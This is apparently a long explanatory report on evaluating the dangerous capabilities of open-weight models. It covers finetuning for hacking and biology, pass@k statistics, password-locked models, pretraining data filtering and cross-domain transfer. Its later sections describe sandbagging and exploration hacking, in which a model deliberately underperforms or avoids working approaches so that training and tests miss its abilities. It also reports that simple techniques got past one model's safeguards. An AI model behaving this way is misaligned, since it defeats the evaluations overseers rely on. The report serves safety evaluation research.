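The choice of score can also hide improvements in reliability. Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on a challenge from 20% to 40%, and that attempts are independent. Pass@1 would rise by 20 points, but pass@12 would rise only from 93% to almost 100%. The Vienna study and CTF-Dojo measured single attempts, so their scores fully reflected such gains. OpenAI's main score reflected them much less, so training might have made gpt-oss more reliable without noticeably changing that score.

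Size and earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because a much larger model later improved a great deal. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters and the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, which is the SFT, RL and other training that follows pretraining.

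| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench, average progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0, general work at the command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

Some of the gain probably came from practice on hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically on security tasks. But the company also trained it on much else, and according to the model card, its hacking ability grew faster than expected as post-training expanded. Its general agent skills improved at the same time (last row of the table). This is compatible with OpenAI's diagnosis. If poor agent skills were holding a model back, training that improved them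 should also have raised its hacking scores.

The comparison has weaknesses. The card describes the harness for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so part of the gain may come from a different harness. Z.ai may also have restarted from the pretrained base instead of training GLM-5.2 further. An attacker with a few million dollars and 264 CTFs might not achieve the same gain. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a large model with earlier agent training has little left to gain.

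### What METR asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft with results for o4-mini, details of the training data and other unpublished material. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

For the review, OpenAI asked METR only to suggest better elicitation or additional tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

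METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. It was especially interested in ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert level, because a model that passed it on all four might count as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran the models and added protocols with deliberate errors to the training.

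METR also wanted OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and to plot scores against the number of attempts. OpenAI did both at least in part. It declined the reviewers' request to use a stronger harness in all the tests because its partial experiments suggested that the gains would be small.

The main unresolved issue was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. METR asked for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose or explain them, or describe how it had registered them.

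OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the finetuned model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. Outsiders can check some of the reasoning. The finetuned model mostly scored lower than o3, so if o3 was below High, the finetuned model probably was too. But OpenAI did not publish the thresholds it used to rate either model, so outsiders can't check whether o3 was below High.

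METR also noted that OpenAI assumed an attacker with limited resources. The review therefore didn't consider what would happen if, for instance, a better-funded biology start-up retrained the model for legitimate work and published the resulting model. An attacker could then start with a more capable model without paying for most of the training.

### Reasons the test may have missed the peak

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have underestimated what finetuning could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harness was simple, and other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents or adding specialised tools. The error bars on some tests were several points wide, so they could have missed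 a modest improvement in hacking.

These weaknesses mostly affect the claim that hacking practice achieves little. The study tried one main training run on one model, and a different set of exercises might have worked better. The claim that gpt-oss was far from carrying out a complete attack is safer, since the model couldn't finish even an easy range.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging an open-weight release only by how much harm it adds beyond the models already available, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still judges gpt-oss by its added harm, which it calls "limited".

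### Do evaluators finetune models before testing them?

OpenAI's experiment is still the clearest public example of a developer finetuning its own model to make it dangerous before releasing it. Government institutes now test the leading open-weight models soon after release, but their published results are mostly for the models as downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no specific effort to elicit or optimise the models' performance, and that its results probably underestimate that performance slightly.

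The word "slightly" may be too optimistic. A month later, Z.ai announced a model with the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and reported more than twice GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Z.ai knows its own model well and probably spent more than most attackers could, so its result isn't an estimate of what a criminal would have achieved. But it shows that a released model's score can be a poor predictor of how well it would do after further training.

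AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether prompts could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. CAISI points out that people who run the model on their own computers can get around the safeguards whatever the test found.

There is little outside pressure to do more. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight models. OpenAI's commitment to finetuning open-weight models before release is a statement of its own views, and its Preparedness Framework leaves the final rating to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", as METR quotes it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks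 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios.

Recent open-weight models have also made part of OpenAI's method unnecessary. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, or any of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

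CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models do, so whether it refuses must depend on the task. On tasks like SaferAI's, an attacker would have no refusals to remove. The downloaded model would already have much of the improvement OpenAI obtained in biology, and finetuning could add only skill, reliability or better use of tools.

### From failing easy ranges to attacking company networks

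The capability levels in OpenAI's 2025 study are now badly out of date. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going, and OpenAI's explanation for gpt-oss depends on that distinction.

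AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon outperformed GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, then reached 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests.

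Outside evaluators confirmed that GLM-5.3 was strong at hacking, though behind the leading models. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates how far it trails closed models by comparing its score on a combined index of hacking tests with their earlier scores. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI and SaferAI had also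 met little or no resistance from GLM-5.2.

In December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, one of the most tightly controlled American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

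Neither model completed the hardest range AISI had built. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done so. Open-weight models therefore still trail closed ones, but their capabilities have changed greatly since OpenAI's experiment.

That change makes testing finetuned versions more important. If OpenAI's training had improved gpt-oss by several more points, the model would probably still have failed the easy ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro can already break into simulated company networks, so a similar gain could let it break into better-defended targets. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro without modifying it, so its results don't show how much more capable an attacker could make it.

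## Does finetuning add new skills or bring out existing ones?

An attacker who finetunes a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro might teach it to break into networks it could never have entered before, or might only make it do reliably what it already managed once in fifty attempts. Researchers disagree about how often each happens, especially with RL. Some think RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, so the starting model limits what the training can achieve. Others think RL can also produce solutions the starting model would practically never find, if the training runs long enough or teaches the model to combine simpler skills.

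The answer affects how to test for dangerous capabilities. If finetuning only brings out skills the starting model already has, an evaluator can estimate the most a finetuned model could do by giving the starting model many attempts, without training anything. If finetuning also adds new skills, that estimate could be much too low.

### What fifty attempts can reveal

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finds the library's flag 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of finding it at least once in 50 attempts. If training raised its single-attempt success rate from 2% to 64%, an attacker could have matched that large apparent gain by running the starting model 50 times.

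An evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, counts the successes c, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate of pass@50 is 69%. The evaluator averages these estimates over all tasks.

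The average pass@1 for a whole test isn't enough for this calculation. A model that averages 2% on 100 tasks might solve each of them 2% of the time, which gives a pass@50 of 64%. Or it might always solve two of them and never solve the other 98, which gives a pass@50 of only 2%.

Pass@k also reflects what someone could do with a model only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy in most hacking, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. It is much harder in biology, where a novice with fifty laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one works. Training that makes a model right the first time could therefore add more danger in biology than in hacking, even if the model learns nothing new.

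### Evidence that RL concentrates on existing solutions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics that the team kept out of training.

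| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the starting model solved 23 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

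A model can sometimes guess the answer to a mathematics problem, and is more likely to do so with more attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model got 25 right in some, but less than 5%, of its attempts. For 24 of those, it produced at least one sound solution. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

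Their explanation is that RL learns only from the model's own attempts. It strengthens approaches that often work and weakens the rest, including some that a few unusual problems need. SFT on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finetuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model with both few and many attempts. This fits the Vienna study of privilege escalation, in which imitating a much stronger teacher produced most of the gain.

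However, the models in these experiments just wrote an answer and submitted it. They couldn't run a command, read the output and change their plan, the way a hacking agent can. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many such turns might lead a model to new solutions. Their training runs were also fairly short.

### Longer training and combined skills

Whether RL adds new skills may depend on how long the training runs. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which prolonged RL let a model solve tasks that its starting model failed even with many attempts. It concludes that the ceiling set by the starting model's abilities may apply only to the training methods and durations that researchers have tried.

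A model might also learn to combine skills it already has separately. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, without ever showing them f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to apply one function to the result of another, and they could also do this in new settings. The models knew only the parts at the start, so RL had no complete solution to strengthen. A cyberattack also consists of steps that a model may know individually, so this way of gaining new abilities could be important for hacking.

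Other experiments have had less success in getting RL to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chained algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen some chains in SFT, even when it could solve each part. Examples with two parts were enough for RL to extend the skill to chains of three to five. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but the improvement often disappeared when a problem needed two of them together. Programming skills may be easier to combine, perhaps because joining two pieces of code takes less invention than joining two ideas in a proof. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model learned to combine programming skills, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

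The clearest gains come from artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested a model before RL on 80 problems in five levels of difficulty. The model solved none in the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts, but after RL it reliably solved such problems within 16. However, these problems required shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could also be rewarded for using an invalid shortcut.

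*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming heavily, so they don't meet the first condition. Hacking probably varies by task. Published CTF solutions are plentiful, while full records of intrusions into well-defended companies are presumably rare, so RL might improve a model more at such intrusions than at CTFs.

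For the models that developers release, the gains seem to come mostly from better use of existing skills. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 models trained with RL to their starting models on physics and mathematics. When the starting model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change came from finishing in time. Otherwise, the trained model was right more often. The trained models rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts. PrivEsc-LLM 4B's improvement under RL similarly came mostly from completing tasks within the limit on rounds.

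### What happened with 1,024 attempts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves, depending on the model, the training data and the test. They trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave each version 1,024 attempts at every test problem. BoxNet, the last test in the table for each model, requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

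| Model and test | pass@1, before → after | pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction. Each competition has only 30 problems, so Qwen's changes amount to two problems lost in one year and two gained in the other. In 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved one of the lost problems three times and the other once, and chance could easily explain such differences.

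The BoxNet results are stronger evidence that finetuning can add new skills. Qwen solved 51 of the 100 problems at least once after training, up from 34 before. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts before training and 749 of 1,024 afterwards. Its true success rate was therefore very probably below 0.3% before training, and training raised it to about 73%.

Even this doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. Suppose training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 1%. Pass@1024 then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, so the problem appears newly solved, although the model could already solve it occasionally before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of RL, changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies is enough to produce both kinds of result in the table.

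They also compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, using a language model to sort 16 answers per question from each version by method. The trained version used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, the starting model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that such methods were new, since a method the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

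No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacked an ability before finetuning. A more useful question for security is whether the starting model could have succeeded at a cost a real attacker would pay. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% mostly saves money for someone searching code on a private machine, but against a live network it could create a new danger, even if the model learned no new strategy.

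### Why RL needs some success to begin with

In RL like that of the library task, eight attempts teach the model nothing if they all earn the same reward. For a task with success rate q, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability of this as

q^8 + (1 − q)^8.

| Success rate per attempt (q) | Chance that all eight attempts score alike |
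|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |

At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of the groups are wasted, so the model learns least from the tasks that would extend its abilities the most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason ordinary RL tends to stay within the starting model's range. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training with a reward for the final result alone can take exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the starting model.

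Trainers can make more attempts per task. At a 5% success rate, making 64 attempts instead of eight reduces the share of tasks on which every attempt fails to about 4%, but each task takes eight times as much compute. If the success rate is one in a million, trainers can't practically make enough attempts.

Starting with SFT usually takes less compute. A few demonstrations can raise the success rate enough for RL to improve it further. The Vienna team trained PrivEsc-LLM 4B this way. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the effect on puzzles that apply four text operations in a row. SFT on combined operations brought a model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. RL without the SFT stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens.

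However, starting with SFT may limit what RL can add. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas RL after SFT only made the model more consistent at what it could already do.

The trainers can also reward partial success. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 software tasks and set the reward to the fraction of hidden checks that each attempt passed. An attempt that passed three of 12 earned 0.25, so eight failed attempts could still have different scores. If a change broke any existing feature covered by the tests, the reward was zero. The method suited their starting model because its failed attempts often came close, with the median one passing 86% of the target checks on one benchmark.

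A CTF flag only shows whether a model succeeded, but many attacks have intermediate stages that a program can check. Mastermind's training already included partial rewards for progress towards a crash. AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps, and someone could in principle reward a model for each one. A model that never completes the attack could then still learn from the steps it does complete, so a 0% completion rate before training doesn't mean that RL would fail.

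### Abilities hidden on purpose

It is hard to check whether finetuning has brought out everything a model can do, because nobody knows the model's full ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding a model's abilities on purpose. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then finetuned this locked model without using the password. The locked model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

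The locks covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one locked area, such as algebra, usually unlocked the others too, sometimes even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from a field that had never been locked recovered much less.

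The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed well below its hidden ability, however many examples it was trained on. They point out that this weakens a test in which Anthropic finetuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. OpenAI's supervised finetuning of gpt-oss on demonstrations from a forerunner of o3 has a similar weakness.

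RL worked without demonstrations if the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability from a model imitating Pythia 1B, a weak model that can write a little working code. Pythia 1B was so poor at mathematics that RL had few correct answers to reinforce and recovered much less of the hidden ability. When the locked model produced random tokens, RL recovered nothing, although the ability was still there. A failed RL run is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

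These locks were fairly shallow because finetuning had added them. In a toy experiment with very small models, locks that were present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to remove, which was still a small number.

Other researchers later strengthened the password locks with circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of chosen topics, in this case whenever the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, good prompting still recovered the hidden ability. It helped to show the model solved examples or to write the first words of its answer. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations directly, didn't work. On programming problems, only finetuning recovered the ability. It worked whether the model was trained on the programming problems or only trained to stop refusing.

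An evaluator who relies on prompts may miss an ability that a small amount of training would reveal. This risk seems greater for long tasks, such as those involved in hacking, than for multiple-choice questions.

### Knowledge that was never there

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models trained without the relevant knowledge, unlike locked models, which have it but don't show it. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as models trained on ordinary data on general tests, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

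The team then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning the models on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit-breaking, one such safeguard, failed even when the team finetuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, because the models still had the knowledge. Training on Wikipedia did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, because they had none to recover.

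The best evidence that bringing out an ability and adding one are different processes is that the first took one demonstration and the second took 300 million tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different models and subjects, but it suggests that if a little training produces a large gain, the model probably already had the ability.

RL seems to have a similar limit with facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models recalled general knowledge much better after RL when they had few attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Most of the gain therefore came from facts the starting model already contained but rarely produced.

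Filtering has a serious weakness. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, and a model with web access could find public passages like this itself. Adding circuit-breaking made the models worse at using a passage, but none of the defences withstood finetuning and a passage together. The team also acknowledges that 10,000 finetuning steps isn't many for someone who can already run 100. It expects good data to be harder for an attacker to get than the extra steps, because others had spent over $200,000 producing the documents and questions used in the study.

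The results may not apply to the largest models, and they come from multiple-choice tests, which measure factual knowledge and not the ability to make anything. They may not apply to hacking either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. Some hacking knowledge is like this, such as the details of an obscure industrial control system. But much of hacking is reasoning about code, and a developer can't filter out programming without ruining the model. Missing knowledge of Docker may have held back PrivEsc-LLM 4B. Practice on other tasks didn't fill that gap, though a manual in the prompt might have.

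### When is a finetuned score an upper bound?

Suppose an evaluator finetunes a model on hacking, and the model then solves 40% of a test. It might still do much better in real use, either because an attacker trains or equips it better than the evaluator did or because it held back during the test.

The score is an upper bound on what attackers can achieve if the evaluator's team has at least as much skill, data, computing power and time as they do. A large company can reasonably claim this about a lone criminal. The claim gets weaker with time if the model is open-weight, because its files remain public while training methods and harnesses improve, and no team can match everyone who will ever work on the model. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test when better methods appear and restrict the model if the new score is too high.

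A separate problem is that a model may deliberately perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Finetuning should remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, the training rewards better performance, and the training is effective enough to change the behaviour. The score should then be close to the model's real ability, and the evaluator can add a margin for any ability the training didn't bring out.

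The condition about training tasks can fail when there are few of them. Suppose five of ten hacking tasks are used for training and five for testing, and only one of the ten involves disabling a company's security monitoring. If that task is in the test half, a model that holds back only on it will never hold back in training. Such a gap is more likely because evaluators deliberately choose training tasks that differ from the test, to avoid teaching the answers. Password locks opened across subjects, which suggests that finetuning can sometimes overcome the gap, but the poor results with demonstrations from unlocked fields suggest that it can also fail.

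SFT rewards a model for imitating the demonstrator, so it may teach the model to do worse if the model could outperform the demonstrator or succeed by methods that no human would use. RL rewards results, so it avoids this problem where a program can recognise success, as one usually can in hacking. In biology, however, the grader may not be able to tell an excellent plan from a plausible one.

There is a good argument that the training will work when the other conditions hold, because getting a model to stop holding back is a simple change, like getting it to stop refusing, and should take few examples. Experiments with password locks support this. But a capable model might behave differently when predicting a human's text, as in SFT, than when writing its own, as in the test. It could then imitate the demonstrations well and still hold back afterwards. In RL, a model could avoid trying the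 approach that works, which researchers call exploration hacking. Its attempts would then all score alike, and the training would have nothing to reinforce. Evaluators can counter this by suggesting approaches to the model or giving it demonstrations to start from, but only if they can think of the right approach themselves.

Password-locked models let evaluators rehearse the whole procedure on a model whose hidden ability they already know. However, Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models directly on the good behaviour they later hid, so it may have been easier to recover than an ability that a model had hidden strategically. Evaluators also can't rehearse recovering an ability that nobody knows about.

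Finetuning can also lower a score without sandbagging. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics and programming together, its pass@1 on a set of programming contests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. But the trained model failed every attempt at one problem that the starting model had solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts, because its programs all ran too slowly. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should therefore test the starting model and several stages of training, each with many attempts, and count a task as achievable if any version solves it.

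An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. If the evaluator's training teaches a skill that the starting model lacked, the score overstates the danger of a closed model that customers can't finetune. The score doesn't overstate the danger of an open-weight model, because attackers can do the same training.

By these standards, the hacking score of OpenAI's finetuned gpt-oss was a reasonable upper bound on what most attackers could get from the model in August 2025, when few of them had RL software as good as OpenAI's. Attackers today could exceed that score by giving the same model a better harness and training it to imitate far stronger teachers.

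## Does training in harmless fields improve dangerous skills?

A developer might make a model better at hacking without training it on hacking, for instance by teaching it to repair software. Attackers could do the same with data that nobody thinks to restrict. Both depend on cross-domain transfer, a change in performance in one field caused by training in another. An experiment on small models suggests that training in programming improves hacking little, but the companies and institutes that study the leading models believe it helps a lot.

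### Hacking practice on an imaginary computer

The experiment on small models was a side comparison in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study whose aim was to produce records of hacking without any working computers to attack. Old CTF challenges often can't be run because their organisers shut down the servers after the competition, but competitors publish write-ups of their solutions. The team collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions and left out any competition that appeared in its tests.

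Two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 then acted out each challenge. One played the competitor and saw only what a real competitor would see. The other played the terminal and made up a realistic reply to each command, guided by the write-up and the correct flag. If the competitor got stuck, the terminal could add a short hint. None of the commands ran. The team kept the record of a session only if the competitor found the right flag and the record passed checks on its format and its agreement with the write-up. After the team removed very long records, 9,464 remained.

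SFT on these records raised Qwen3-32B's average score on the three CTF collections that the CTF-Dojo study also used from 22.0% to 33.4%. The trained model solved 82.4% of the high-school tasks, 13.5% of the university tasks and 17.5% of the professional ones.

Some of what the models learned, such as repeating themselves less, had little to do with security and should help an agent in any field. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 repeated the same action three times in a row in 46.4% of its attempts. After training, it did so in 19.2%. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 17.4% to 7.4%.

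Training on poor records could also make a model worse. When a single model wrote each record in one go, instead of two models acting it out turn by turn, the records were tidier and contained fewer mistakes. Training on them cut Qwen3-14B's score on the high-school tasks from 60.4% to 34.1%, whereas training on the acted-out records raised it to 73.6%. Too little variety also lowered the score slightly, to 58.2%, when the records came from only a tenth of the challenges.

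### Models already trained to repair software

Zhuo and colleagues also gave the hacking training to two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had already finetuned to fix software bugs. The table compares them with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The scores are averages over the same three collections (323 tasks in total).

| Model | Before hacking training | After hacking training |
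|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| Software repair, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Software repair, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed to debug or complete code do not transfer to hacking, which requires more exploration, skill at spotting weaknesses and familiarity with security tools. This could explain why the repair models did no better than the ordinary ones, but it is a poor explanation for a score of zero. The ordinary 7B model solved about a third of the high-school tasks, so a model of that size can solve some of them without special training.

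The smaller repair model's score of zero may reflect damage from narrow training more than a lack of transfer. When the researchers read its attempts, they found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, and they suspected that it had severely overfit to software repair. An agent that doesn't follow the harness's instructions will fail however much it knows about security.

The scores after hacking training fit this explanation. The smaller repair model gained 16.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary model, and the two ended level. Every hacking record was in the test harness's format, so the training would have restored the repair model's ability to work in that format. If its lower starting score had come from weaker security knowledge, the same training probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

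The larger repair model is better evidence for the team's conclusion, because it could still follow basic instructions and nevertheless scored below the ordinary model on all three collections. But it trailed by 34 tasks, and 31 of those were at high-school level. If the cause were a lack of advanced security skill, the gap should not be so concentrated in the easiest tasks. (The ordinary model solved few of the harder tasks either, so there was less room for a gap there.)

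A bigger problem is that the study has no score from before the repair training. The repair models started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in programming, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report how that version did on the hacking tasks. If the 32B Coder model would have scored 5%, repair training raised its score, but if it would have scored 30%, repair training lowered it a lot. Comparing the repair models with the ordinary models can't settle this, because they differ in more than the repair training.

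Still, neither repair model ended ahead of the ordinary one after hacking training had taught them to use the harness. If repair training had given them a useful skill that they couldn't show in an unfamiliar harness, it should have appeared by then. This is mild evidence against transfer, unless the hacking training erased the skill (such forgetting is common in finetuning). A better test would train the repair models on a few harmless tasks in the hacking harness, which would fix their instruction following without teaching them any security, and then repeat the hacking tests.

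### Where did Claude Mythos Preview's ability come from?

Unlike the small repair models, which were trained on one kind of work, leading models are trained on many kinds, and their hacking has improved greatly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because it was so good at hacking. The company wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

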